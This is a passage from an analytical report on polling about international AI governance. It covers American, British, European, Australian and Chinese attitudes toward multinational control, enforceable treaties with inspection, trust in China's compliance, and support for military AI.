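This result shows less support for an international approach than it seems to. A public-private partnership could be entirely American, made up of the Pentagon and a few Californian companies. Respondents who wanted Americans in charge could also split their answers between that option, private firms and the US government, while those who wanted several countries involved had only one natural choice. The question was also about running AI systems, not regulating them. Someone might want Google to operate its own models and international inspectors to check them.

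### What goes with choosing a multinational partnership

Sargent and colleagues also examined which attitudes went with each choice, holding age, sex and household income constant. Their model compares each option with "none of the above". For a multinational partnership it has the form

ln(chance of "multinational" / chance of "none of the above") = 0.208 × (monitoring score) + other terms

Each extra point on the monitoring question adds 0.208 to the logarithm, which multiplies the odds (the fraction inside the logarithm) by e^0.208, or about 1.23. Suppose that among people who score 5 on monitoring, 20 choose a multinational partnership for every 40 who choose "none of the above". The model then predicts about 25 for every 40 among otherwise similar people who score 6, and about 57 for every 40 among those who score 10.

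No other option gained as much support from people's wish to have AI monitored. The corresponding multiplier was 1.12 for the US government and 0.91 for private firms, and public-private partnerships showed no clear change. People who want AI watched closely seem to think several countries would do it better than one company, and perhaps better than the US government.

People who placed more value on American leadership were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point on the leadership question multiplied the odds by about 1.18. But these people were more likely to choose every option on the list over "none of the above", even a foreign government, which suggests that they mainly had firmer opinions. The multiplier for the US government was larger, at 1.26, so each extra point for leadership slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing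 a multinational partnership instead of the US government.

People more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were not clearly more or less likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above". They were more likely to choose the US government (a multiplier of 1.14) or private firms (1.11). The estimates therefore imply that people who fear China more have a stronger preference for American control over a multinational partnership, though Sargent and colleagues did not test that comparison directly. They conclude that the United States and China may have to reduce their rivalry before Americans accept non-American institutions, but their correlations cannot establish that.

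These choices also varied with income. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were more than twice as high for people in households earning $50,000 or more as for those in households earning less than $25,000. Richer respondents also chose public-private partnerships more often. An institution that looks popular among people who choose one may therefore be less familiar to poorer Americans, or less trusted by them.

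RAND's survey and Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment seem to give conflicting results for Americans, but their questions were very different. RAND's respondents could decline to choose, and many did, so its result describes the people who had a preference. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to pick a proposal in every pair and could choose based on its purpose. The result of Fathom's survey, in which international coordination only narrowly beat full American control, falls between the two. Some Americans like the idea of sharing authority over AI, but there is no sign that a large majority prefers it to national control.

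### Working with allies

Most Americans want the United States to develop AI with friendly countries. Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's spring 2025 survey, 42% wanted the country to advance its AI technology with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% wanted it to work alone. The broad coalition was the choice of 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans, but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone.

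Those respondents were choosing partners for *developing* AI, and the question did not cover rules. A person could want Britain, Japan and South Korea to pool chips and researchers with the United States in order to beat China. Support for such a coalition is compatible with the whole arms-race argument, including the premise that no agreement would restrain Beijing.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a proposal for the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, similar to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. Fifty-five percent supported it, 26% opposed it and 19% were not sure. Democrats supported it by 55% to 28%, Republicans by 49% to 33% and independents by 60% to 16%.

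The 16-point lead among Republicans has a margin of error of about 13 points after allowing for weighting, so it is probably real but could be small. The six-point difference in support between Democrats and Republicans is well within sampling error.

In a chart, the AI Policy Institute labels this proposal "Coordinate with allies on standards", but the question asked about "other countries". Allies appeared only in the supporters' argument, which was that coordinating with them would make standards more effective and stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. The opponents' argument was that agreements could constrain American companies while "adversaries like China" faced no restrictions. Voters who accepted both descriptions would have pictured a group of friendly states that excluded China. Others may have thought of the nuclear and aviation agreements in the question,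 many of which include China. The 55% combines these two groups, so it does not measure support for standards that China helped to write.

Republicans favored limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries by 59 points (72% to 13%), compared with 16 points for shared standards. The US government can impose export controls by itself, whereas shared standards would give foreign governments some say over American companies, an objection included in the question's summary of the opponents' argument.

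## Treaties with inspection and penalties, and trust in China to comply

An enforceable treaty would intrude more on American companies than the shared standards that 55% of likely voters supported, because foreign inspectors would visit data centres in the United States as well as in China. People who accept premise 5 of the arms-race argument think that even under such a treaty, Americans would keep to the limits while China secretly ignored them. It is hard to tell how many people agree, because respondents can't judge whether a treaty would restrain China unless the question explains how it would work.

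### The parts of an enforceable treaty

A treaty needs a limit and someone to check that members respect it. The limit could range from a ban on one kind of weapon to a halt to all work on superintelligence. Sargent and colleagues describe proposals for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This body would keep a register of approved operators, inspect the places where companies train AI models, and require real-time technical reports from systems in use.

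Members that broke the rules would face penalties, such as losing access to advanced chips. The limits would also bind the respondent's own country, which is easy to overlook when a question asks about stopping dangerous AI. The treaty would also have to specify what other members may do if a rival cheats, including whether they may resume the forbidden work.

Pollsters have often asked Americans about limits on AI, but usually as rules for American companies. The best evidence of opinion on a limit enforced by an international agency comes from a survey about weapons. None of the most relevant American polls specified a penalty or asked what should happen after a violation.

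### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Respondents considered a treaty that would ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control, and have an international agency enforce the ban. Seventy-four percent wanted the United States to work towards such a treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Support must have been lower among independents, since both parties were above the overall figure. If independents made up a fifth of the sample, about 66% of them were in favour.

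In a public consultation, unlike an ordinary poll, respondents read a briefing on the proposal and arguments for and against it, and say how convincing they find the arguments before giving their own view. Experts from each side review the text for accuracy and balance, and check that the arguments are the strongest ones available. The 74% is therefore an estimate of what Americans would think after hearing a fair summary of the debate. Many respondents may have had no opinion on autonomous weapons before the survey, and a real campaign over a treaty would be much less balanced.

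The sample came from several opt-in panels and had a response rate of 7.9%. The researchers weighted it by party and the usual demographic traits, but people willing to read policy briefings may still differ from those who are not.

Most respondents found the arguments on both sides of the treaty convincing, but the supporting arguments convinced more of them (74% to 81%) than the opposing ones (60% to 64%). The supporting arguments included the claims that the risk of autonomous weapons getting out of control is too high and that nobody will know the true risks until armed forces deploy them. The opposing arguments included the claims that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that enemies who decided to use them could gain the upper hand if the United States constrained itself and its allies. The second opposing argument was the closest the consultation came to testing premise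 5, although it covers enemies who never sign as well as members who cheat.

More than half of the people who found the argument about enemies convincing still favoured the treaty. At least 60% of adults found the argument convincing and 74% favoured the treaty, so at least 34% did both (60 + 74 − 100). However, majorities found arguments on both sides convincing, so respondents may have called this one convincing without giving it much weight.

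The argument about enemies was also no more persuasive than ordinary complaints about regulation. In the same survey, 59% to 69% of respondents found the arguments against government testing of AI programs convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation. If Americans thought that rivals made restraint pointless, they should have found the arguments against a weapons treaty more convincing than the arguments against testing.

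Support for the treaty has fallen seven points from 81% in March 2024. If the earlier survey was about as precise, the change has a margin of error of about four points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A general loss of enthusiasm for regulation doesn't fully explain it either, because support for the survey's five domestic proposals shifted less over the same period, ranging from a two-point rise to a four-point fall. Americans may have become more afraid of rivals' weapons or less confident in international agencies, and the totals are compatible with both explanations.

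### From weapons to general AI

Weapons are in one respect a hard test of public support for a treaty, because an enemy's autonomous weapons could kill Americans directly. The fear of being the only side to hold back should therefore be stronger than it is for chatbots or research tools. If about three-quarters of Americans would still prefer a joint ban, they probably don't think agreements with rivals are worthless in principle.

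In other respects, a treaty on weapons is easier to support than a limit on general AI. Hardly anyone expects to benefit personally from a machine that selects human targets, but limiting general AI could delay things voters want. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83% of adults called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. The consultation's 74% does not measure how many people would accept a treaty that might delay a cancer drug.

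The prohibitions in a weapons treaty are also easier to describe than those in a treaty on superintelligence. Human Rights Watch (2025), which campaigns for a weapons treaty, wants to prohibit systems that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. More than 120 countries support calls to negotiate such a treaty. A treaty on superintelligence would have to restrict research and computing power before the dangerous system existed, and would apply to commercial laboratories that also make ordinary products. Respondents could reasonably trust inspectors to recognise a banned weapon but not a banned training run.

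### American polls on halting superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the best-known American poll on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online for the institute in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until they can show that it is safe and controllable, or should never build it. According to Bryson Gillette, 30% chose "never", which leaves roughly a third of adults who wanted a halt only until developers can show safety and control. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

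The institute published the poll three days before its Statement on Superintelligence. The findings support the statement's call for a prohibition, but they don't show support for a treaty, because the question did not specify whether the halt would apply in one country or everywhere and did not mention inspectors or penalties. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that named two companies intending to build it, Meta and OpenAI. Both are American, so many respondents may have pictured a rule for American companies and not considered Chinese laboratories.

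In the same questionnaire, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 64% wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never build it, at least 23% (59 + 64 − 100) must have held both views. These people consider competition a good reason to develop superhuman AI but do not think it justifies going ahead now.

Sixty-seven percent also thought superhuman AI would be developed, while 23% thought government action or technical obstacles would prevent it. So at least 31% of adults opposed building it under present conditions but expected somebody to build it anyway. People evidently can want a halt even if they doubt it will happen, and the same could be true of a treaty if they doubt that China would comply.

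When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a very close second. People who knew little about current AI capabilities preferred technology companies. Choosing a scientific organisation is a weak form of support for international control, because such a body could set standards or give advice without the power to inspect data centres.

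Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the survey defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Sixty-one percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% can't be compared directly with the previous year's 64%, which includes people who would allow superhuman AI once developers had proved it safe, some of whom might not call themselves opponents. This question was also about companies and did not mention other countries.

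The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll did ask about other countries, and 55% of voters supported shared safety standards. That proposal was much milder than a ban on superintelligence, yet it had less support than the weapons treaty (74%). Much of the gap comes from the 19% who were not sure. Among voters who took a side, 68% supported shared standards (55 out of 81).

The table sets out how much of an enforceable treaty each question included.

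| Survey | Proposal | More than one country | Enforcing agency | Penalties | Rivals who don't comply | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Not specified | In an opposing argument | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Shared safety standards | Yes | No | No | In an opposing argument | 55% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | Not specified | No | No | No | 64% |
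| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | Opposition to companies building superintelligence | Not specified | No | No | No | 58% |

None of these questions was about a deal between Washington and Beijing. The polls that mentioned superintelligence did not mention a treaty, and those that mentioned an international agreement were about weapons or standards. Even taken together, the polls do not show whether most Americans would support or reject an enforceable treaty on superintelligence.

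### How far Americans trust China

In a survey by the conservative group America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development. The share was 82% among Republicans, 66% among Democrats and 75% among swing voters. Only 4% of Americans had a great deal of trust in the party to comply.

The group published these results without a date, a sample size or the name of a polling firm. Its summary cites a White House document from 2022 and was online by July 2024, so the survey is at least two years old and predates the current generation of AI systems. The question's wording also encouraged distrust, because "Chinese Communist Party" is a more hostile label than "China" or "the Chinese government". Respondents might have answered differently if they had known that inspectors would check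 compliance.

Even so, it is plausible that a large majority distrusts China, and newer surveys also suggest this. In a March 2026 Pew poll of about 3,500 people, 17% of Americans were confident that Xi would do the right thing in world affairs, twice the share in 2023, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). Sixty percent also lacked confidence in Trump's handling of relations with China, so Americans could distrust their own negotiator in a treaty as well as China's.

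YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) has the most recent question that mentions AI. In the week after Trump's May visit to Beijing, 53% of 1,068 adult citizens said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese ones, 10% said they should, and 36% were not sure. Support for sharing medical research was much higher, at 39%. The AI result is a problem for critics of the race who hope the two countries will at least cooperate on AI safety research, although the question did not mention safety and respondents could have imagined companies handing over trade secrets.

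A person can oppose sharing research with a rival and still want a treaty. A treaty limiting both countries would not require American companies to give China any technology, although inspectors might learn some secrets. The YouGov result is better evidence of whether Americans regard China as a partner than of whether they expect it to keep an agreement.

General attitudes to China have warmed. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports a Chicago Council survey from July 2026 in which Americans gave China an average of 39 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), up from 26 in 2024. The average rose among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Trust in Chinese compliance may have risen too, but none of these newer surveys repeated the older question about AI agreements.

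### Whether distrust defeats support for a treaty

Someone who doubts China's word can conclude either that a treaty is pointless or that it needs strict inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union took the second view in the 1980s, when they agreed to inspect each other's missile sites although neither trusted the other.

A little arithmetic shows when each conclusion makes sense. Let p be the chance that China would keep a treaty of its own accord, and d the chance that inspectors would catch it in time if it cheated. The chance that the treaty either holds or gives the United States a timely warning is

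p + (1 − p) × d

Inspection is worth far more to a voter who distrusts China than to one who trusts it. A voter who thinks China is only 20% likely to comply would give a treaty without inspection a 20% chance of protecting her. If she thinks inspectors would catch 70% of violations, that chance rises to 76% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7). For a voter who thinks China is 90% likely to comply, the same inspections raise the chance from 90% to only 97%.

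But if she thinks that China could easily hide its data centres, and puts d at 10%, the treaty has only a 28% chance of working and she may well oppose it. Her distrust of China is a reason to oppose the treaty only if she also doubts that inspectors would catch cheating. The formula ignores the fact that a high chance of getting caught should discourage cheating and so raise p. It also assumes that the other members are ready to act on a warning, which would be no help otherwise.

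These surveys measure something like p, but they do not measure d. They do show that distrust of China and support for restraint often occur in the same people. When America's New Majority Project first asked about the pace of AI, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid development in the United States. Since 74% doubted that China would keep an agreement, at least 40% of Americans (66 + 74 − 100) must have held both views. These people accepted restraint without any promise from China, and half of respondents still preferred limits after considering the threat of Chinese leadership.

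In the same survey, 43% thought a Chinese lead in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development in the United States. Since 74% distrusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply, at least 31% distrusted it but did not rank a Chinese lead as the greater risk. Politicians therefore can't assume that people who expect China to cheat also favor faster AI development.

Opinions on cooperation with China in general show a similar pattern. In Kafura's survey, 57% preferred friendly cooperation and engagement, while 40% preferred actively limiting the growth of China's power, even though China's average rating of 39 was well below the midpoint. In the YouGov survey, 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy and only 22% called it friendly or an ally, yet 35% wanted a closer relationship, so at least 13% of Americans wanted closer ties with China without calling it friendly or an ally.

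Distrust probably has more effect among Trump's core supporters. In Kafura's survey, 61% of Republicans identified with his Make America Great Again movement, and 63% of that group wanted to limit Chinese power. Among other Republicans, 57% preferred cooperation. At most about 45% of all Republicans therefore chose cooperation, about 30 points below Republican support for the weapons treaty a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the surveys differ in subject and method, but it suggests that a treaty can appeal to many Republicans who don't want friendlier relations with China, perhaps because they see it as a way to hold China back.

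Sargent and colleagues also found little sign that fear of China turns people against a multinational partnership altogether, though they did not specify in their question whether China would be a member.

Americans' widespread distrust of AI companies offers a parallel, since it seems to go with a demand for checks rather than a belief that rules are useless because companies might evade them. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The parallel is imperfect because a federal agency can fine a company or close its data centre, but no international agency could do the same to a nuclear-armed state that refused to let it in.

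The evidence counts against the idea that distrust automatically defeats support, but it doesn't show that distrust raises the demand for inspection. To show that, researchers would need to measure respondents' trust in China, then describe the same treaty to all of them, with inspectors included for a randomly chosen half. If the inspectors raised support mainly among people who distrusted China, distrust would be creating a demand for verification. If those people opposed both versions, the politicians who dismiss a treaty as naive would have judged their views correctly.

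### Binding America and responding to cheats

Many Americans also seem willing to accept limits on their own country. YouGov asked which countries should be allowed to have nuclear weapons in an ideal world, and 44% chose none of the countries listed, which included the United States. Thirty-one percent would allow the United States to have them, and 11% would allow China. This suggests that a rule binding every country appeals to more people than one that lets the United States keep its weapons, though it doesn't mean that 44% would want the United States to disarm while China kept its warheads.

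In Gallup's 2025 survey, 53% of respondents said they would support American autonomous weapons if other countries developed them first. If that survey and the Maryland consultation both represent the same public, at least 27% of Americans (53 + 74 − 100) would like a treaty banning the weapons but would support building them if rivals did. The two surveys used different samples and methods, so that figure is only a rough guide. People with both views might support a treaty that released the United States from its obligations once inspectors had proved that China was cheating, but reject one that kept the United States bound during a long dispute.

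## Opinion in Britain, Europe, China and elsewhere

The arms-race argument is made on behalf of "the West", but most surveys that test it are American. People in other Western countries may not see the race as theirs. They could think China is ahead without wanting their own country to compete, or want a strong national AI industry and still favour a treaty that limits it.

### Which country people think is ahead

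When pollsters ask which country leads in AI, people outside the United States usually name China most often. In Public First's June 2026 poll, people in 11 of the 15 countries surveyed saw China as the leader, Dahlkamp reports. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. GZERO Media (2026) lists the 11 as Canada, France, Germany, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. Public First did not poll in China, Flanders-China notes.

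The view that China is ahead in AI was widespread but not overwhelming. Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* reports that fewer than half of respondents held it in each of the four countries it covers besides the United States, although The Next Web wrote that "a clear majority" did in each of the 11 countries. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who named neither country.

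| Country | China leads | US leads | Named neither | China's share of those who named one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 49% | 36% | 15% | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% | 30% | 63% |
| Canada | 40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| France | 40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| United States | 24% | 51% | 25% | 32% |

In Germany, only 23% saw the United States as dominant. Many people outside America would therefore find the argument that the West must protect its lead odd, though a third of people in Canada and France had no view on who was winning.

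The poll also suggests that people worry more about AI itself than about rivalry between states. Slightly more than a third of respondents included AI development among their biggest worries for the next five years, a larger share than chose geopolitical rivalries, according to GZERO Media. Their common fears were job losses, losing control of advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Some may have counted a hostile government among the bad actors, so concerns about AI and China can overlap.

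The five countries where people were most pessimistic about what AI would do to society were all Western, and the arms-race argument is made on the West's behalf. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most hopeful.

### Whether American allies want to compete

Many people want AI from their own country more than they want either superpower to win. The Next Web reports that Public First's respondents trusted domestic models most. Among foreign suppliers, they trusted Japan most, followed closely by the United States, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More than three-quarters thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. Yet most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

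A British experiment tested whether naming a rival increases support for a national AI industry. For Diffusion's *UK Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 and split them at random into three groups. The first group rated how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI capabilities. The second group's question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third's added "before China does". Diffusion ran the survey in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, and its report advises advocates on messaging.

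| Version of the question | Extremely important | Very important | Moderately important | Slightly important | Not very important at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 25% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| United States named | 34% | 29% | 19% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| China named | 32% | 23% | 18% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

Mentioning reliance on the United States raised the share who answered "extremely" or "very important" from 53% to 63%, while mentioning China raised it only to 55%. Diffusion's published margin of error of 2.7 points implies that each third of the sample is about as precise as 440 unweighted respondents, so the margin for the difference between two groups is between six and seven points. The effect of mentioning the United States is therefore probably real, but the effect of mentioning China can't be distinguished from zero.

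Diffusion concludes that the China wording polarises people, but the data only half support this. The share answering "extremely important" rose by seven points, slightly more than chance would easily explain, but the three-point rise in "not very important at all" is within the margin of error. The share choosing either of the two lowest answers rose only from 17% to 18%, so there is little sign of a backlash.

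There is better evidence that the China wording affects people who voted in 2024 for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The share of them who answered "extremely important" or "very important" rose from 50% to 70%. Among Green voters it fell from 39% to 31%, but they made up only about 6% of the sample, so fewer than 60 saw each version and the fall could easily be chance. As in the United States, the populist right seems to respond most to the idea of beating China.

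The experiment varied the argument as well as the country. The American version was about dependence and the Chinese version was about coming first, so the results don't show that Britons resent the United States more than they fear China. A version that ended "rather than relying on technologies from China" might have been just as effective. The question also didn't mention safety. In the same survey, 65% said AI was developing too fast and 2% said too slowly, close to the American figures, so support for British AI evidently doesn't imply support for developing it quickly.

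In a 2024 British poll, Public First asked whether the country should prioritise staying at the technological frontier or responsible development, even if that let other countries like China take the lead. Responsible development won by 43% to 39%, and the disagreement cut across parties and demographic groups. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promoted the results, described support for the two sides as similar. The split resembles the one Politico found among Americans in September 2026, but the British poll predates today's AI systems, and opinion may have changed since.

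"Staying at the frontier" also assumes that Britain is already there. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said in 2025 that the country would be "one of the great AI superpowers". Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants faster AI adoption, thought Britain had only a slim chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI and should aim to lead in using it instead, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. But in a mid-2025 Ipsos poll of 3,727 adults for the institute, 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity.

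If Mökander is right, Britain has no lead to lose, so premise 3, that slowing down would mean losing the lead, hardly applies to it. Strict British rules would also do little to slow the American companies that are ahead, apart from those with laboratories in London. The British therefore give up less than Americans do by supporting safety. The same is true of most of Europe, Canada and Australia.

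The argument also assumes that allies would share in an American victory. Polls on subjects other than AI suggest that many people in allied countries would not take this for granted. In a defence poll by Public First (2026), 61% of Britons, 59% of Germans, 58% of Canadians and 55% of the French wanted their country to put its national interests first even if this limited support for allies, as did 53% of Americans. People in the allied countries were more likely to prioritise closer ties with Europe than with the United States.

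Australians' trust in the United States has also fallen, by five points since 2025, while their trust in China has risen by eight points, according to the Lowy Institute's *Global powers and world leaders* (2026). Twenty-one percent had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, and 54% expected China to be the most powerful country in ten years. Politicians in London or Canberra can't rely on loyalty to Washington to make voters accept faster AI development, although these findings don't mean that allied publics are neutral between the two powers.

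### British and Australian views on limits and treaties

The clearest British result on a treaty dates from October 2023, when YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (ControlAI, 2023) reports that 60% supported an international treaty to ban AI smarter than humans. A global watchdog for AI had 78% support and 8% opposition. The higher support for a watchdog is consistent with some people wanting supervision without a ban.

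YouGov polled 2,344 adults for ControlAI again on 16 and 17 January 2025. The published questions covered limits in Britain, but not a treaty or China. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 60% support for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI, 63% for prohibiting AI that repeatedly improves itself, and 75% for prohibiting AI that can break out of its environment. It also reports that 82% supported mandatory testing by the government's AI safety institute. Support for a ban was the same as support for a treaty fifteen months earlier. Although two separate polls can't settle the question, there is no sign that Britons would back the ban only if other countries joined it, or that they object to foreign involvement.

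ControlAI also says that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". That phrase could mean stopping superintelligence or developing it more slowly, so the 60% is the safer figure for a ban. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) uses the poll as evidence that the public wants far stricter rules than the government does. Other British surveys support this, but people who want to ban smarter-than-human AI do not necessarily oppose AI research. In Public First's 2024 poll, a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people called a bad idea than a good one.

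Surveys by research institutes also find demand for rules, though their questions are milder. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with the technology. Diffusion cites this as support for regulation and says it rose from 62% in 2023, but feeling more comfortable with a law in place is a weaker attitude than demanding one. According to NatCen, a British research organisation, the same survey found that 58% wanted an independent regulator to make sure that AI is used safely. Asked to choose in Diffusion's own question, 85% said that Britain needed stronger laws and 10% preferred voluntary guidelines.

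In Diffusion's survey, 80% also distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% (85 + 80 − 100) wanted stronger laws from a government they did not trust to control the technology. Distrust and demand for rules also go together among Americans who doubt that China would keep an agreement. Futurism reports that 44% of Americans had at least some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, and that trust was much higher in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands.

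The Safe AI Campaign surveyed Australians twice in about six months, and almost two-thirds thought AI was moving too fast both times (*Australian attitudes towards AI regulation*, 2026). The report's summary also says that "most" Australians say the risks outweigh the benefits, but the figure it gives is 46%. The result on AI's pace matches British and American results closely enough to believe, despite the sponsor.

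Britons and Germans also differ from Americans by preferring international AI rules to national ones, according to Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment. European publics may therefore be more willing than Americans to bind their own countries, which have less to give up. Governments haven't always shared this preference. Starmer announced in early 2025 that Britain would "go our own way" on regulation (Global Government Forum, December 2025). Some politicians have since moved closer to ControlAI, and more than 125 British lawmakers back its campaign to have the government formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026).

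### Support for military AI in nine countries

Of all the uses of AI, military use should be the most likely to make people think about rival powers. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines what correlates with support for military AI. It uses a January 2026 online Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

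Respondents rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were not lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The lethal ones ranged from identifying possible targets for air strikes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country rated that defence system lowest on average, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain (3.89).

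Jungherr and colleagues then averaged the six ratings and estimated how the average varied with people's other attitudes, also measured on seven-point scales. Leaving out age, sex and education, their model is

support = country's baseline + 0.45 × (benefits of AI) + 0.17 × (hawkishness) + 0.10 × (confidence in the international order) + 0.10 × (risks of AI) − 0.02 × (trust in major powers) − 0.01 × (moral opposition to lethal autonomy)

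Germans' opinions of AI as a civilian technology predict their support for military AI much better than their hawkishness does. Hawkishness here means accepting military force, for example agreeing that war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests. Between two otherwise identical Germans, the model predicts that support for military AI will be 0.9 points higher for one who rates the benefits of AI two points higher, but only 0.34 points higher for one who is two points more hawkish.

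People with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that people who see international rules as weak would want more weapons. Some people who trust the rules may think that strong armies uphold them. Alternatively, people who tend to agree with any survey statement may have scored high on the benefits of AI, its risks and confidence in the international order, which could produce small positive coefficients for all three.

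The positive coefficient for risk surprised the researchers. They suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful and, expecting other states to use it, conclude that their own army needs it. This is the reasoning behind the arms-race argument. They also suggest that people who rate the risks highly may simply consider AI important, and they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

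People who distrusted China were no more supportive of military AI than other people in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, and in Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States were. European support for military AI seems to have more to do with the war in Ukraine than with a technological race with China.

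Even these effects are small. In Germany, moving from complete trust in Russia to complete distrust (six points on the scale) raises predicted support by only about a quarter of a point. Jungherr and colleagues also had not planned to analyse each power separately, which makes a chance finding more likely. And someone can approve of AI in the army without wanting companies to build general AI faster.

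### What surveys show of Chinese opinion

Surveys that include China find its public hopeful about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts China among the most optimistic countries, along with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore. Worldwide, 59% of respondents said in 2025 that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous.

In the military study, respondents in China and Taiwan were more supportive than those elsewhere and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. Chinese politics alone is unlikely to explain this, since Taiwan is a democracy that fears a Chinese attack. Optimism may explain part of it, because differences in attitudes, such as views of AI's benefits, accounted for about half of the variation between the nine countries. That variation was only about 5% of the total, so people within each country differed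 from each other far more than the average Chinese respondent differed from the average American one. Jungherr and colleagues also found that the average across all six uses is not strictly comparable between countries, because people in different places may use the scale differently.

People in China may expect AI to improve their hospitals and schools without wanting a race or caring whether the best model is Chinese or American. Rivalry would be a more likely motive if Chinese respondents who distrusted the United States also tended to support military AI, but the study found no clear association between the two. Distrust of the United States may be too common among Chinese respondents for such a pattern to show up.

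The evidence on regulation is just as mixed. Most Chinese respondents to KPMG's survey approved of international AI laws when asked about them separately, but those in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment leaned towards national rules. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from the research behind the KPMG survey, reports that people in emerging economies trust AI more and are more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate. If this is true of China, people there have less reason to ask for a slowdown, whatever they think of the United States.

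These results come from online panels, which tend to miss older and rural people, so they probably overstate Chinese enthusiasm even after weighting. If panel members rate the benefits of AI one point higher than other Chinese people do, and the military study's model holds for both groups, the survey overstates support for military AI by 0.45 points.

Some respondents may also hesitate to contradict the government, even in an anonymous survey. Beijing promotes AI development at home and calls for global AI governance abroad, so this caution could inflate support for international rules as well as enthusiasm for AI.

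Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow down AI even if America does not". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 1.9, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. This method needs a much larger sample than a direct question to give an equally precise estimate.

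Even a perfect survey of Chinese opinion would reveal little about what the Chinese state will do. American politicians can lose their seats for slowing AI down, or for refusing to. Chinese leaders face no competitive national elections, and they can shape the news and censor critics. They could race to develop AI without public support, or sign a treaty that a public enthusiastic about AI had not asked for. Policy may also shape public opinion, since people may be hopeful about AI partly because state media have praised it for years.

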